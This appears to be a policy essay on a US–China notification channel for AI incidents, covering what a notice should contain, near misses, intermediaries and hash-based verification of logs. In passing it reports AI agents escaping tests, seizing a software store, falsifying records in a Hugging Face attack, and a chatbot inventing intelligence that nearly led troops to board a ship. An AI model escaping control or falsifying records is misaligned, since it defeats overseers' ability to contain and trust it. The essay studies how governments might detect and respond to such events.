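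Their exclusions cause more difficulty. They would use other means for "clearly adversarial, state-attributed incidents" and keep arguments about attribution out of the channel. This would prevent the channel from filling up with accusations, as the US–Russia cyber line did. But the minister does not know on the first night whether the intrusion is adversarial. If her intelligence chief thinks it is, an official might decide not to use the channel, just when asking the other government would help. The rules should let a government ask "Is this yours?" without making an accusation, and let the other answer "We do not know yet" without appearing to confess.

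A civilian channel would also miss accidents that only armed forces know about. A Huxiu column retells a CNN report of 18 September about an incident earlier in 2026, during the conflict between the United States and Iran. An intelligence analyst for American special operations forces used a chatbot that wrongly reported that a Chinese cargo ship was taking nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft took off and troops prepared to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN had four sources, the Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it did not know of the matter. The State Department might not have known either. The columnist suspects that CNN's report prompted the September talks, but his only evidence is that they were two days apart.

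Neither Ruhl nor Karson and Koh set a deadline in hours, although both stress speed. A fixed limit would be hard to apply, because a government may hear of the event long after the company did. The duty to notify could instead start when any official learns that an agent has entered a listed system. The official would send a first message within a few hours, then daily updates until the agent stopped. This rule would leave it to domestic law to decide how soon the company must tell the government.

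### Chinese views

Chinese officials have welcomed the talks but do not treat them as a replacement for wider arrangements. On 28 September a foreign reporter suggested to Guo Jiakun that the new mechanism resembled the American approach, which focuses on safety and warnings between particular parties. China had previously favoured broader, multilateral rules on ethics and human control. Guo replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI and that China would also keep talking to the United States, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). He did not say whether China's position had changed.

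The practical argument for China's preference is that an AI agent that breaks into a hospital in one country may also break into hospitals in others, and a bilateral channel would not notify those countries. Karson and Koh reply that two parties can agree faster than many, and that the US and China lead in AI. The 1986 nuclear convention combined speed with wide reach by sending one notice to many recipients through an agency, but no AI agency yet has both governments' confidence to do the same.

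Some Chinese specialists expect cooperation to grow. Fudan University's centre on AI governance (2026) called the long-term prospects "promising" and thought that the May summit had made AI a more pragmatic part of relations between the two governments. Wu Xinbo, who heads international studies at the same university, told Global Times after the Shenzhen meeting that working teams should now put the presidents' understandings into practice. Ruhl notes that Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, has cited the 1972 agreement as a model for managing rivalry with the United States.

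Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, is more guarded. He thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). This is a fair description of what American officials have said. Notification is still possible, since the Soviet and American navies also wanted an advantage over each other, but Washington's aim gives Beijing a reason to examine every question on the form for what the answer might reveal to the Americans.

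China has its own reasons to want warnings of AI incidents. Karson and Koh point out that Xi has repeatedly asked for systems to monitor technology and respond to emergencies, and recently mentioned technological loss of control. They think the best protection against bargaining over the channel is for both governments to see similar risks, because neither would then be doing the other a favour by joining.

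### Reasons to doubt it

According to VietNamNet, Trump said on 26 September that he did not want closer cooperation on developing AI because the United States was far ahead and a leader does not want to share. He added that he and Xi had spent little time on the subject, and that much of that time went to discussing his new name for the technology. His refusal applies to technical advances, and a government can report an intrusion without handing over a model. But the people filling in the form would know the president's view on sharing and would probably leave out anything doubtful.

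VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said on a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the September results might be close to the most that relations would allow. China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, so each side worries about what the other might gain. McGuire still thought a dialogue could build some confidence.

The dispute over distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another company's model, is a more specific source of mistrust. On 8 September, Huxiu reports, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this, but China still took part in the talks twelve days later. The accusation could affect what a Chinese notice contains. If an escaped agent ran on a model that had been trained on an American model's answers, the model's name or behaviour might support the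 accusation. The company would want to keep both out of the notice, and a Chinese official could describe the intrusion truthfully while helping to hide evidence of distillation.

Bessent has spoken of "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks. An American official who shares that view may be slow to believe that a future intrusion from China was a laboratory accident.

Ruhl argues that China's habit of leaving calls unanswered shows that the two governments need more practice, though it is usually cited as a reason to expect that nobody would use the line. He has at least one encouraging example. In 2020, when Chinese commanders feared an American attack, the senior American general, Mark Milley, reportedly used the defence line to reassure his counterpart. But that call concerned an attack the Americans had not made, so it provides little evidence that either military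 would call about something it had done.

### What belongs in a notice

The break-even rule treats a notice as one thing with one cost, but the sender can choose what to put in it. Suppose that an extra detail lowers the chance of retaliation by Δ and has a revelation cost of k. If retaliation would cost the sender L, the detail is worth including when

Δ · L > k.

With L at 100, as before, a detail that does 5 units of harm has to reduce the chance of retaliation by more than five percentage points to be worth including. A detail may pass this test in one notice but not another. Once the hospital has matched the time and the server addresses with its own records, further proof that the agent came from the sender's country adds almost nothing.

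The table gives a judgement on each of nine details that a notice could include. "Defensive indicators" are traces that help defenders find and remove an intruder, such as server addresses, stolen passwords and file fingerprints.

| Detail | How much it reassures | What it reveals | When to send it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Moderately, because the victim can check it | Very little | At once |
| Systems affected | Greatly, if the list includes some the victim had missed | Where the agent went, which the victim mostly needs to know | At once, marked as incomplete |
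| Whether anyone intended it | Little by itself | A lapse of control | At once |
| Whether the agent has stopped | Greatly, unless it turns out to be wrong | How well the company controls its agents | At once, with the degree of certainty |
| Contact | Moderately, because the victim can ask questions | Almost nothing | At once |
| Defensive indicators | Greatly | Some of the agent's methods | At once, limited to what defenders need |
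| Model identity | Little | Capability, and possibly weaknesses | Only if defenders need it |
| Root cause | Greatly, once there is evidence for it | Weak safeguards | In the follow-up |
| Scale | Greatly, if more attacks seem possible | Capability and missed alarms | Victims at once, the rest later or never |

The statement about intention should be specific enough that evidence could disprove it. "No government office ordered, paid for or took part in this test" is more useful than "This was an accident", which is impossible to check. A leaked contract between the company and an intelligence agency would disprove the more specific statement. An honest government would have to ask its own agencies before making that statement, and some of them may not answer by morning. An official who cannot confirm it should write that the government knows of no government role in the test and is checking.

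The agent's status is the detail an honest sender is most likely to get wrong. If OpenAI had sent a notice on 5 July 2026, when its staff shut down the software store that its agents had taken over, it would have reported success three days before agents escaped again. The form should therefore let the sender report that the agent has stopped, that the company has cut it off but not found it everywhere, or that its condition is unknown.

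The first message should include defensive indicators even though they reveal something about the attack method. The sender loses nothing by sharing a leaked password, but sharing an unknown flaw in widely used software would be dangerous. For such a flaw, the sender can first tell the victim which service to disconnect, then explain the flaw when the software's maker has a fix ready. This gives the victim most of the protection without showing it how to carry out the attack.

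Naming the model usually helps the recipient's intelligence service more than its hospitals. The exception is a model that anyone can download, since defenders could run it and watch how it behaves. Many Chinese companies release their models this way, while the leading American companies mostly do not. A rule that required both governments to name the model would therefore look equal but harm the United States more. A better rule would require the name only when the public can already download the model.

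To understand the scale of an incident, the recipient needs to know how many of its own systems the agents entered and whether more may follow. The sender can report this without revealing how many agents took part or how they divided the work, details that the recipient doesn't need and that would interest a competitor.

### Two messages about the hospital

A first message to the minister could fit on half a page. The times and the wording here are invented:

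> At 21:40 GMT yesterday, an AI agent from a company in our country entered computers at your hospital. The company was testing the agent and did not mean it to leave the test. We know of no government role in the test and are confirming this with all our agencies. The company shut the agent down at 03:10 but has not finished searching for copies. The agent used the attached server addresses and password. Please cancel the password now. The agent may have entered other systems in your country, so please tell us if you have seen anything similar. An engineer and an interpreter will answer the number below at any hour. We will write again within 24 hours, even if we have learned nothing new.

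The minister can act on this message before she believes it. Her staff can cancel the password, look for the addresses in other hospitals' records and check whether the intruder's activity ended at 03:10. If the activity continued after that, either the company has lost track of the agent or the message is false, and in both cases her staff should keep the networks closed. If it stopped, she has a reason to wait for the next day's message.

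The sender has given away very little. The rival learns that a company was testing an agent that can move through a hospital's network, but the hospital's own investigators would have discovered that anyway. The rival does not learn the model's name, the purpose of the test, how the agent chose its steps or what made the company notice.

The follow-up, perhaps a week later, would explain the open outbound connection and list every system that the agent had entered. It would report what the agent had copied, where those copies had gone and how the company had destroyed them. It would also correct any errors in the first message. If the agent had entered at 21:15 and not at the time first reported, the sender should say so and explain the mistake, because the minister's investigators will find the difference anyway. The company could offer to send engineers to help restore the records, though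 the hospital might sensibly refuse them access to its computers and ask for written advice instead.

The sender could leave some facts out permanently. The rival does not need to know which internal alarm worked, or that two others failed. Leaving out a failed alarm would be harder to defend if the failure meant that the same incident could soon happen again. In that case, the sender could say what the company had changed, for example that test machines are no longer connected to the internet, without describing every weakness that led to the change.

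### Whether to include near misses

The Chinese cargo ship is a difficult case for any trigger. The event probably would not count under Karson and Koh's definition, since nobody needed an urgent, large-scale response after the analyst cancelled the boarding. It would count under a cross-border trigger that covers possible effects, because American troops had been about to board a Chinese ship.

If CNN's account is right, Beijing would have learned from a prompt American notice that special operations forces were relying on a chatbot, that it had invented evidence and that only one person's double-check had prevented a boarding. The notice would have left China more alarmed. But Beijing read the story in the press some months later, without an American explanation, and might reasonably wonder how many similar cases had not leaked. The chance of a leak is part of d, the chance that the rival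 finds out without being told. Governments may underestimate the chance of a leak when a near miss has many witnesses.

A duty to report all near misses would still be a mistake, because the number of reports alone would make it unworkable. Huxiu reports that a British research centre recorded 306 cases of AI systems escaping control in July 2026, or about ten a day, and companies presumably catch many more that no outsider sees. Staff who received ten harmless notices a day would soon stop reading them closely.

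An event belongs in the urgent channel only if the recipient can act on it. If the engineer closes the connection while the agent is still probing, the rival can do nothing useful with an urgent message. If the engineer stops the agent just after it has posted the hospital's password on a public website, the event belongs in the channel because the hospital needs to know at once, even though no one has broken in yet.

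Lessons from the rest could go to the regular dialogue. Twice a year, each side could describe the kinds of failure its companies had seen, without dates, company names or the capabilities involved. In June 2026, for example, it would have been valuable to hear that several developers had found that test agents could reach the internet through a software store. The descriptions would have to be specific enough to act on. A government could still hold back its best lessons while collecting the other side's, but such cheating would do little harm, because a company that fixes an open connection does not weaken its rival.

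Military near misses like the one involving the ship fit neither arrangement well. They are too sensitive for a meeting that includes companies. The existing defence talks could cover them, perhaps starting with a general account of how each military checks machine-written intelligence.

### Whether to use an intermediary

An outside body could examine evidence that neither government would show the other. But it would need a secure office, staff who read both languages, and the trust of two governments that disagree about where it should be based. China favours the United Nations, where the United States may suspect that any staff member would pass information to his own government. China's foreign ministry would have similar doubts about a laboratory in California.

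The first message should not go through an intermediary. The minister needs it by morning, and each additional office adds delay and another chance for it to get lost, as Norway's announcement of its rocket launch did in 1995. The first message also contains less that a state would want to hide than later messages do.

A third party becomes more useful after a week or two, if the rival still suspects an attack and the sender will not release the company's logs. The governments could agree in advance on a list of perhaps a dozen engineers from countries acceptable to both. Three of them would visit the company, read the logs on its own machines and report only the answers to a few fixed questions: whether the test existed before the intrusion, whether its instructions named the hospital, and whether the logs show a person directing the agent after it had left the test.

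This arrangement keeps the details secret but still reveals that something went badly wrong, and it works only if the engineers see everything. METR and Redwood Research examined only a week of records after the Hugging Face attack. A similar limit would leave out any record of a meeting a month earlier at which someone decided to leave the connection open. The rival should therefore help choose the period the engineers examine, even if it cannot read the records itself.

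### Checking a notice without inspecting the model

Most claims in a notice concern what an agent did, and these can be checked without examining the model. The hospital can start by withholding one detail, such as the odd name of a file the agent created, and asking the sender for it. Only someone with access to the agent's records or the hospital's is likely to know the name, so a correct answer is good evidence that the agent came from the company. It doesn't show whether the company meant the agent to enter the hospital's systems.

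A second check makes it harder to rewrite the evidence. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always produces the same string, but changing a single letter produces a different one, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from the string. The company could calculate a string for its logs on the first night and include it in the first message. If it later showed the logs to the three engineers, they could repeat the calculation to confirm that nobody had altered them since.

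The company can also calculate a separate string for each log entry, so that it could show the entries about the hospital and keep the others secret. It would need to add random characters to each entry before calculating the string, because otherwise the rival could guess a short entry, calculate its string and see whether it matched.

None of this would expose a log that was already false on the first night. Agents falsified records in the Hugging Face attack, and a dishonest company could do the same. Independent records would help. If the company rents its servers, the cloud provider has records of when they ran and how much data they sent, and an agent that can edit the company's files usually cannot edit the provider's bills. A false account would then have to match the partial records held by the hospital, the company and the provider. This evidence is weaker if the company owns its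 data centre, as some large developers do.

Sealed plans could help a rival check, to a limited extent, whether an incident was intentional. Before each hacking test, a company would write down the test's purpose, permitted targets and start time, calculate the string from this plan, and send only the string through the channel. The rival would learn only that a test was coming. If an agent later broke into a hospital's network, the company would reveal the plan, and the rival could confirm that it had been written before the test and listed only a mock network as a target.

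An attacker could file such a plan as a cover story, but it would have to file one before every operation and make the operation look like the test in the plan. To make empty plans riskier, the governments could let the three engineers open a few at random each year and ask the company for evidence that those tests took place. This would be merely tedious for a company running hundreds of real tests, but an intelligence service that had filed twenty plans without running any tests would have no genuine evidence for any plan the engineers opened.

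These checks would not expose a real test in which someone had deliberately left the connection open. The minister would then have to look at what the agent did inside the hospital. If it copied everything it could reach and sent nothing back, a stray test is more likely. She should probably disregard the sealed plan if the agent went straight to the defence minister's medical file.
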